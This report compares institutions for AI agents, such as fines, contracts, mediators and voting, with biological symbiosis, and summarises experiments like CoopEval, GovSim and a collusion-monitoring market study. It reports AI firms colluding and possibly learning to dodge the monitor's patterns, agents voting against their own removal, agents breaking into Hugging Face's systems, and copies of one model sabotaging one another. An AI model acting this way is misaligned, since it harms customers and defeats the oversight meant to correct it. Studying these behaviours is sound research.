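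Successful communities met each principle more often than failed ones, though the difference for the eighth could plausibly be due to chance. The differences were largest for fair shares and accountable monitors. In one forest in Nepal, for example, villagers paid and supervised the guards. In another, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

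These are associations, and causation can run the other way. One study of forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated. Critics also think some of the principles are too rigid. African herders often negotiate access to land as they go, and a study in Zimbabwe found villagers who preferred consensus to penalties.

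### How a fine changes a game

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other player does. Suppose a new rule fines defectors 4 points, and a monitor catches them half the time. Defecting now costs an average of 2 points, which gives these expected payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

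Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. If both players understand this, nobody pays the fine. In general, cooperating is the better choice when the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is more than 1. With a fine of 4, the monitor must catch more than a quarter of defections.

Mistaken fines weaken the rule. If the monitor wrongly fines cooperators 10 per cent of the time, they lose an average of 0.4 in fines, while defectors lose 2. The difference of 1.6 still makes cooperation the better choice. At 30 per cent, the difference falls to 0.8 and defection is again the better choice.

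A larger fine can make up for poor detection, but only if the offender can pay it. If a player has only 2 points to lose, the monitor must catch more than half of all defections. A monitor also leaves the pair worse off if it costs more than the 2 points per round they jointly gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

### Contracts and mediators

Players can also agree on a penalty themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied contracts in which a defector gives 1.5 points to a cooperating partner. With the payoffs above and no fine, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 4, and the cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 1. Cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players should accept the contract, because it raises each player's payoff from 2 to 3.

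The paper proves a more general result for games in which everyone can see the full state. If one agent can propose any contract within a wide enough range and the others can veto it, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the group's total reward. The division can be very unequal, however, because the proposer keeps the entire gain and the others get only what they would have had without a contract.

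Christoffersen and colleagues then trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. A contract lets one agent give another some of its reward for each square of river the other cleans. In this game and one about overharvesting, their training method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller. The agents could not break a contract because the software changed their rewards automatically.

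In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other mechanisms, using six language models in four social dilemmas. They told every agent to maximise its own points. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners each round but could see a new partner's record. Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them according to a plan everyone could read.

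A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma by promising to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for any player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets a payoff of 3 by delegating too and at most 2 by playing independently. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

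| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection for successful models made a bad result slightly worse when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, but it led to almost full cooperation when there was repetition, mediation or contracts. This is encouraging because competition between developers could have a similar effect.

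In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation if the record is detailed, but the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They may have been bad at using the information, since a shorter history worked better than a longer one. The success of contracts depends on perfect enforcement. Real agents would need a court, or a trusted party holding the money, to make sure the losing side paid.

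### Published rules in a simulated market

Contracts between sellers cannot be expected to stop price-fixing, because the sellers gain from it and the customers have no say in them. An outside authority has to set the penalty. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI*, using the same market as Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can avoid competing by each taking over one product.

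They compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division and applied published penalties. A first offence brought a warning. Repeated offences brought fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of the round's profit, and a persistent offender could be suspended. Firms received a notice of their status every round and could return to good standing by competing again.

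| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with strong or severe market division | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The penalties reduced market division in all six pairings of models, including pairs from different companies. The written ban had little overall effect, and in two pairings market division was worse on average with the ban than without it. This fits the reasoning behind fines, since a ban with no chance of a penalty does not reduce the gain from collusion.

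An ideal fine would deter firms without ever being imposed, but the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The program also looked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. They don't report whether buyers paid less. And because the firms subject to penalties also received a notice every round, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

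### Agents that govern their own fishery

The communities Ostrom studied made their own rules. GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, was an early test of whether language models could do something similar. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

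If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for everyone to take 12. Each agent therefore has to restrain itself and expect the others to do the same.

Most of the 15 models emptied the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best. Its resource lasted the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, averaged over the lake and two similar settings. Among the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22 per cent when the agents could not talk to each other. Adding a greedy newcomer to an established group cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53 to 33 per cent. These models are now old, so the effects of communication and newcomers matter more than the survival rates.

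In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make binding laws for the same kind of fishery. After discussion, each agent could propose a law, such as a catch limit or a payment to poorer members, by writing it as a short program. Software tested the law and the agents voted on it. If it passed, it applied in every later round. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, spread over eight models. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

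| | No laws | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough, with nothing to spare | 5% | 5% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement with plentiful fish was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. In the harshest condition, each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and the lake eventually yielded only 28, enough for four agents. The agents often proposed removing a member but almost always voted against it when they could see who would be removed.

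Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised the success rate in the harshest condition from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. In 10 of the 11 successful runs, all five agents survived. The agents still had to pass a law to share the money, but they no longer had to choose a victim. Voting helped most when there was a solution every voter could accept.

### Proposals for institutions of agents

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws seven principles from the study of human institutions and applies them to a future in which AI agents do much of science.

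| Principle | Example for AI-run science |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Agents earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their position by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Different jobs stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a result is sound separately from whether it is important |
| Judgements are varied and independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different model families |
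| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn rewards, and later findings can change a paper's standing |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals, and agents choose the methods |
| Institutions learn | Researchers compare rules in experiments and revise them |

Törnberg offers these principles as hypotheses and reports no tests of them. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that applies five of them but has not yet shown whether they work. Earlier results from Ballestero and colleagues suggest that mixing models, as the fourth principle recommends, would help only partly. In another earlier experiment, Rehm's agents could revise their own laws, but this did not save them when fish were scarce.

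In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large economy of trading AI agents to emerge without a plan and with few barriers between it and the human economy. Automated traders are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the stock market, and a crash among agents could spread in a similar way. The paper therefore suggests partly separate markets, perhaps with a special currency whose exchange for ordinary money people could control.

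They also propose auctions to divide resources fairly, "mission economies" that reward agents for working towards public goals, and digital credentials that let agents check whom they are dealing with. In one example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for payment in the agents' currency, then spends it on something that matters more to its user. CoopEval tests such payments on a small scale through its contracts, but does not test the currency, the mission economies or the separation of markets.

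Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point out that researchers in multi-agent systems spent decades developing norms, reputation systems and formal messages for software agents, and that most current language-model agents use little of this work.

### Agents that can be copied and replaced

Human institutions usually deal with people who cannot easily change their identity, but an AI agent's operator can copy it, erase its memory or rename it. For example, the OpenAI agents on the German wiki used thousands of names.

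Reputation has a serious problem when agents can easily take new names. Suppose the members of a large group play the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, cooperating with strangers but defecting against anyone known to have defected. An honest agent gets 3 per round, while an agent that defects and takes a new name each time gets 4. If a new name costs more than 1, for example because newcomers must pay a deposit that they lose by defecting, the honest agent does better.

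Clear limits on who may use a resource face the same problem. A catch limit of 10 tons per fisher does not protect the lake if one operator can register twenty fishers. The limit has to apply to the operator, who also has money and a legal identity to lose. Törnberg likewise argues that accountability should rest with identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what their agents did and which models they used.

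Copying can also make a reputation more informative. One copy's behaviour is evidence about the others, and a cautious partner could test a copy many times before dealing with it. But this evidence is less useful if the copies have different instructions, and it goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

Agents may not consistently fear loss either. In seven of the eight models in Rehm's fishery, agents were more willing to vote for their own law when it removed another agent than when it removed them. One model voted for its law 85 per cent of the time in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. This looks like self-preservation, but in a separate test, changing one sentence in the prompt could move an agent's willingness to approve its own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A fine has the same weakness, because it directly influences an agent only if the agent's instructions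 or training make it care about the money.

Prices, mediators and prepaid contracts depend less on who the agent is. A seller who is paid first doesn't need to know whether the buyer will exist tomorrow. Hard limits, such as a cluster that refuses to run jobs beyond an operator's budget, work even if the agent is indifferent to penalties. Repeated interaction and suspension work only if the agent, or its operator, cannot return under a new identity.

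AI agents can also change faster than the members of human institutions. Valencia's farmers could refine their rules over generations because the farmers themselves changed little. A developer can replace every copy of a model at once, so a penalty that deterred the old model may not deter the new one. But software rules can also change quickly, and researchers can test them on thousands of simulated rounds before anyone relies on them, which human communities could not do.

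### Who sets the purposes

Ostrom's principles describe how a group can sustain cooperation, and a harmful group can use them too. A cartel has a clear membership, its members watch one another's prices, and they punish anyone who undercuts. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs tracked one another's prices and punished undercutting without any agreement. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms in CoopEval could also support collusion at other people's expense.

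For this reason, Törnberg wants people to decide what agent institutions are for and which risks are acceptable, and to answer to those their decisions affect. Agents could still choose how to pursue the goals. Experiments that measure whether agents keep to a goal cannot establish whether the people who chose it had the right to.

When agents vote on their own rules, the people who design the ballot still have some control over which rules pass. Rehm presented agents with the same law for removing a member in two forms. When the removal would happen at once and the ballot named the victim, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a future crisis, so the ballot named no victim, 55 per cent were. Showing voters the law's full source code did not close the gap.

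## Comparison with biological symbiosis

Species have depended on one another for hundreds of millions of years without courts, contracts or votes. Symbiosis is any close association between species. It includes mutualism, in which both partners benefit, as plants and the fungi in their roots often do, and parasitism, in which one benefits at the other's expense, as a tapeworm does in its host. The same species can do either. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* mentions a root fungus that normally helps plants but causes a wilting disease in tobacco.

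Mutualism does not require a shared goal. Natural selection favours traits that help an organism or its relatives reproduce, so a trait that helps another species can last only if it also benefits the organism that has it. Each partner has something like a separate objective, and any goal of the pair is only apparent. Biologists use terms such as "cheats", "rewards" and "sanctions" to describe effects on reproduction, without implying that a plant intends anything.

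Helping usually uses resources, so a partner that took the benefits and gave nothing back should reproduce faster and eventually replace the helpers. Biologists have proposed several mechanisms that could prevent this.

### Bacteria that share a soybean

A soybean plant feeds bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings on its roots, called nodules. The bacteria in turn fix nitrogen, converting nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy that they could use to multiply.

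Suppose ten families of bacteria share one plant. A family that fixes nitrogen gives up 1 unit of growth, and the healthier plant then produces 3 extra units of food, which all ten families share equally. The family gets back only 0.3, so it loses 0.7. If all ten fix nitrogen, each gains 2, but any one of them would gain 0.7 more by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. A family that had the plant to itself would keep all 3 units, so it would gain 2 by fixing nitrogen.

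In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans penalize bacteria that don't supply them with nitrogen. They replaced the air around some roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which cut nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1 per cent of normal. They compared these bacteria with bacteria of the same strain in ordinary air. They ran the experiment on whole plants, half of a plant's root system and single nodules. In each case, preventing bacteria from fixing nitrogen cut their reproductive success by about half.

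The plants seem to have done this by restricting oxygen, since the idle nodules let in less of it within 48 hours. A shortage of nitrogen probably doesn't explain the result, because Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to multiply. In the example above, any sanction that takes more than 0.7 from an idle family makes helping the better choice, much as fines did for Ostrom's farmers.

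Real cheats might lose less than these bacteria did. In argon, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps using energy to make hydrogen, so these bacteria probably saved less energy than a true cheat would. A cheat that used the energy it saved to more than double its growth would still gain from cheating, even with a 50 per cent penalty.

Later results are mixed. In two varieties of soybean, another group found no difference in the number of living bacteria between nodules containing normal bacteria and nodules containing a mutant that cannot fix nitrogen. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025) did find sanctions in a relative of alfalfa. The plant shut down the symbiosis in unproductive nodules and activated its defences against the bacteria.

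Plants can't always keep out cheats, such as bacteria that don't fix nitrogen. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* reports that peas could not tell fixing from non-fixing bacteria before nodules formed, so any penalty had to come afterwards. *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation* reports that non-fixing bacteria did not last inside nodule cells, even in nodules they shared with fixing bacteria. Still, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis* describes ineffective strains as ubiquitous, so sanctions may keep a mutualism going without getting rid of the cheats.

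### Trade between plants and fungi

Most land plants trade with fungi that grow into their roots. The fungi supply phosphorus and other minerals and receive 4 to 20 per cent of the carbon the plant captures, according to Milius in *Plants and fungi recognize generous trading partners*. Plants and fungi usually each have several partners, so either side could favour those that give more.

*Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues, 2011) reported that plants and fungi each give more to partners that supply more in return. In one experiment, several species of fungus grew together on the same roots, and one was known to supply more phosphorus than the others. The researchers gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon, then measured how much of that carbon reached each fungus's RNA. The species that supplied more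 phosphorus had received more carbon.

To test whether plants favour the more generous fungal species regardless of what it delivers, the researchers grew roots and fungi in dishes with three compartments and varied how much sugar or phosphorus each had to offer. The generous fungus received more carbon when it had phosphorus to pass on. Roots with plenty of sugar also received more phosphorus than roots with little. The less generous fungus stored much of its phosphorus in a form the plant could not use, and it did not receive more carbon when it had extra phosphorus.

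Kiers and colleagues concluded that plants and fungi each exert control over the other. According to Discover's *The world's biggest market and it's underground*, either partner can drop the other and trade elsewhere, whereas rhizobia can do nothing to retaliate if a soybean starves them of oxygen.

Biological market theory, which dates from the early 1990s, treats such relations as trade among partners that can choose. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, stress that no outside authority enforces contracts in nature, so a trade lasts only if keeping to it benefits each side. They find few convincing examples of cooperation based purely on repeated dealings, despite decades of interest in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and think the evidence for partner choice is much stronger. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, for example, houses glowing bacteria that hide its silhouette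 from below. It expels 90 to 95 per cent of them every day and somehow gets rid of those that stay dark.

Hammerstein and Noë point out that stable trades are typically Nash equilibria and almost always leave some possible gain unused. Human traders can sometimes capture that gain with an enforceable contract, but other species can't write contracts.

### Does the plant really reward good fungi?

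Later work has cast doubt on the market account. *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?* (Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues, 2024) reviewed experiments in which different fungi competed on one plant. Plants gave more carbon to the more helpful fungus in eight trials but not in seven others. In another seven, the fungi were equally helpful or the data were inconclusive.

Even the eight positive trials have another explanation. A plant that is short of nutrients often makes more sugar than it can use for growth, and the surplus may flow to whichever fungus consumes the most. A fungus with plenty of phosphorus is probably more active and consumes more, so it would get more carbon even if the plant didn't respond to the phosphorus it delivered. None of the experiments measured everything the fungi consumed, so they could not rule this out.

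Bunn and colleagues then looked at plants grown in shade, where sugar is scarce. If feeding fungi slows a plant's growth, shaded plants with fungi should grow less than shaded plants without them. Across the studies they combined, the plants with fungi grew more, and the advantage disappeared when the plants received fertiliser. This fits the surplus account better, although the market account doesn't require that feeding fungi slows a plant's growth.

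*From invitation to eviction* (Korai, Korai and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for calling something a sanction. Researchers must measure what the fungus contributed, then show that the plant treated it differently as a result and that the fungus then grew or reproduced less. No one has adequately demonstrated that a plant evaluates its individual points of contact with a fungus in this way.

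As with the language models that followed a rival's price up and down, what looks like a bargain may be something simpler.

Mutualism may not need bargaining. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, simulated one plant and one fungus that stay together for ten rounds and cannot choose other partners. Each partner gathers one resource well, trades part of it, and then grows by the amount of whichever resource it has less of. Stable mutualism evolved in 66 per cent of the 231 combinations of abilities they tried. Others led to parasitism or extinction.

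Their equations show why cheating can fail. Suppose the plant can gather only carbon and the fungus only phosphorus, and both start at size 1. If each gives the other half of what it gathers, both grow by 50 per cent a round and reach a size of 57.7 after ten rounds. If the plant gives only 40 per cent, it grows just as much in the first round, but the fungus grows less and has less phosphorus to return in the second. After ten rounds the plant has reached only 42.7 and the fungus 38.2. Cheating fails here because the fungus is the plant's only source of phosphorus. If the fungus had many other plants to feed it, one plant giving less would hardly affect its size, and the plant could gain by cheating.

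### Partners that share a fate

Partners' evolutionary interests align most closely when they can reproduce only together. If a microbe can pass only from a host to its offspring, its lineage dies out when the host has no offspring. In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice demonstrated this effect with two variants of a virus that lives in bacteria without killing them. The less harmful variant became more common when the virus could pass only from a bacterium to its descendants, but the more harmful variant did better when the virus could also infect new hosts.

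Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, are the best-known case. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another microbe more than 1.5 billion years ago. Most of their genes have since disappeared or moved into the cell's nucleus, and human mitochondria keep only 37. Mitochondria cannot live outside the cell, and nearly all animals and plants would die without them.

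Shared fate encourages cooperation between mitochondria and their hosts, roughly as a shared reward did in the teams that Jha and colleagues trained. Each party helps itself by helping the other, so neither has to watch for cheating. But this works only when their interests match completely. Many plants inherit mitochondria only through seeds, not pollen. In some of them, mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen, which can leave more resources for seeds. This benefits the mitochondria but not the genes in the nucleus, which are also passed on through pollen, and nuclear genes that restore pollen production have evolved in response.

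### When a group becomes an individual

In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the merger that produced mitochondria as one of several "major transitions". In many of these, organisms that once reproduced alone could afterward reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Single cells became animals and plants, and some solitary insects became members of colonies with sterile workers.

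In 2015, Stuart West and colleagues divided major evolutionary transitions into two steps. First a cooperative group forms, and then it becomes a single integrated organism. The second step requires division of labour, communication, mutual dependence and almost no conflict within the group. Most cooperative groups never reach it. For example, plants and root fungi have exchanged nutrients for more than 400 million years and are still separate organisms.

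This test differs from List's conditions for a group agent. A newly merged pair of microbes could reproduce as a unit without having anything like a belief, and a firm can have beliefs and aims of its own without reproducing that way. So evidence that a group of AI agents pursues a goal doesn't show that the group has become a new individual in the biologist's sense.

The biologist David Queller distinguishes fraternal evolutionary transitions, in which relatives combine, as cells do in a body, from egalitarian ones, in which unlike partners combine, as a cell and its mitochondria did. William Hamilton's rule from 1964 explains why they differ. Selection favours helping when r × b is greater than c, where b is the recipient's gain in reproductive success, c is the helper's loss and r is their genetic relatedness. For cells in the same body, r is 1, so selection favours any help that gives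 the recipient more than the helper loses. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. Partners of different species are effectively unrelated, so selection favours help between them only if the helper gets something in return.

Conflict survives inside well-integrated organisms. Male mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype can pass it to 90 per cent or more of their offspring, rather than the usual half, although males with two copies are sterile. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body they depend on. Each new animal normally starts from a single cell. This limits the damage because its cells begin as near-identical copies and most tumours die with the body. West and colleagues concluded that the way groups form often mattered more to these transitions than active suppression of conflict within the groups.

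### Mergers in writing about AI

Some AI researchers see mergers as the main source of complexity in life and intelligence. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulation with 131,072 short random programs. They repeatedly joined two at random, ran the joined program, and split it in two again. A joined program could overwrite any part of itself as it ran. The programs had no objective and nobody scored them. In about 40 per cent of runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* explains this as symbiogenesis, the origin of new living things by merger, in which fragments that were bad at copying one another merged into programs that copied well.

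The simulation is good evidence that organised behaviour can arise without a common objective. It gives no reason to expect that behaviour to be useful, because the programs served no users and the successful ones mostly overwrote the rest.

Evans and colleagues, who include Agüera y Arcas, extend the idea to history. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units, such as larger primate groups and societies with language or writing, and that AI will advance the same way. One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect agents to split into copies, give the copies separate tasks and recombine the results.

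That is a plausible account of how groups come to do things their members can't. It is weaker as a forecast, because the examples leave out groups that failed or stayed as they were. We also can't infer from it whose purposes the larger unit will serve. For example, the scribe's system may have been more intelligent than the scribe, but it could still have been used to tax him.

In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the more radical possibility that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, like the two microbes whose fusion produced complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology summarises their idea in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. The institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* reports Rainey's later view that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation,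 so that selection could act on each combination as a whole. Rainey thinks this could happen if AI systems passed from one generation to the next as part of how people develop.

Heavy use of AI doesn't meet these conditions. A child may grow up with an AI tutor, but the tutor also serves millions of others, and the company can replace it next year. The tutor's success has little to do with how many children that child later has. The proposal describes how to recognise such a merger if it happens, but gives no evidence that one is under way.

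In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno (2026) argue that symbiosis can persist without explicit communication, while an institution needs some form of language, spoken or not. Symbiotic partners do exchange signals. For example, plants release compounds that make fungi branch near their roots. But plants and fungi can't announce rules in advance or appeal against penalties.

In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment on the overnight cluster, teams of AI agents that could not exchange messages did far worse than teams that could, which gives little reason to expect that agents could manage without talking. Those agents had only one night, whereas mutualisms that work without language have had thousands or millions of generations to evolve.

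### How AI agents differ from species

People choose which AI models to keep, mostly based on how well they score, how well they sell and how little they cost to run. This makes the process closer to breeding crops or dogs than to the evolution of a wild mutualism, where selection works on whatever reproduces and no one decides the criterion. Like breeders, developers can select directly for good behaviour, but they can also select for something harmful by mistake, such as a model that merely appears helpful. Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour agents that serve people badly depends on developers having too little control over which models are kept.

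Penalties also work differently in the two cases. A soybean's sanction leaves bacteria that don't fix nitrogen with fewer descendants, so they become less common, but it doesn't cause any of them to start fixing it. Fining an AI agent has no comparable effect unless someone retrains or replaces the model in response, or the agent already acts to avoid fines. The simulation in CoopEval, in which successful models became more common, is closer to the biological case than a single game between fixed models is.

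Bacteria can produce a new generation in hours, while a soybean takes months, but the plant can still control them because it responds within days to a root nodule that isn't fixing nitrogen. This is encouraging for institutions, whose laws change more slowly than AI does. A slow-changing rule can control fast-changing agents if it is applied quickly to what they do and doesn't depend on predicting it. But a developer can change every copy of a model overnight, whereas a new bacterial trait has to spread from a single mutant.

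The available remedies depend on whether partners can leave. Root fungi can trade with other plants, but the agents on the overnight cluster all had to use the same budget, so partner choice could not have helped them. A sanction or a shared reward might have helped. People can often switch to another company's agent, which gives each company a reason to please its users but not to protect other people affected by its agent. Similarly, ants that defend an acacia tree for food do nothing for the animals they drive away.

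Mutual dependence can be a source of trust. The acacia's ants have lost the ability to digest ordinary sugar and rely on the tree's special nectar, while the tree has stopped making some of the poisons that protect its relatives. Hammerstein and Noë argue that this gives the two a strong common interest. But a partner may gain by making the other dependent. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* models fungi that reduce their plants' own ability to take up phosphorus, so that the plants must trade for it. A firm that has replaced its staff with one supplier's agents may be in a similar position, since it can't easily do without the supplier, which can survive losing one customer.

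The comparison with two species fits worst when the agents are copies of one model, because such copies are more like the cells of a clone. Queller would call a permanent group of them fraternal. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems ended their own runs to send information to the others, which looks like a cell's sacrifice for the body. However, Hamilton's rule does not explain the agents' behavior. Cells help one another because their shared genes spread when the body reproduces, but one agent's success at a test doesn't automatically produce more copies of its model.

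Copies with different instructions can also be rivals. Anthropic's three agents, which sabotaged one another over a single program, were all copies of one Claude model. Shared weights made them think alike without giving them a shared interest, whereas identical genes make the cells of a body alike and also give them a shared interest.

Biology supplies hypotheses about AI agents, which experiments with AI agents have to test. In CoopEval, giving agents a record of a partner's past behaviour increased cooperation only modestly. If Hammerstein and Noë are right that partner choice sustains trade in nature, the gain should be larger when agents can also refuse a partner with a bad record and look for a better one.
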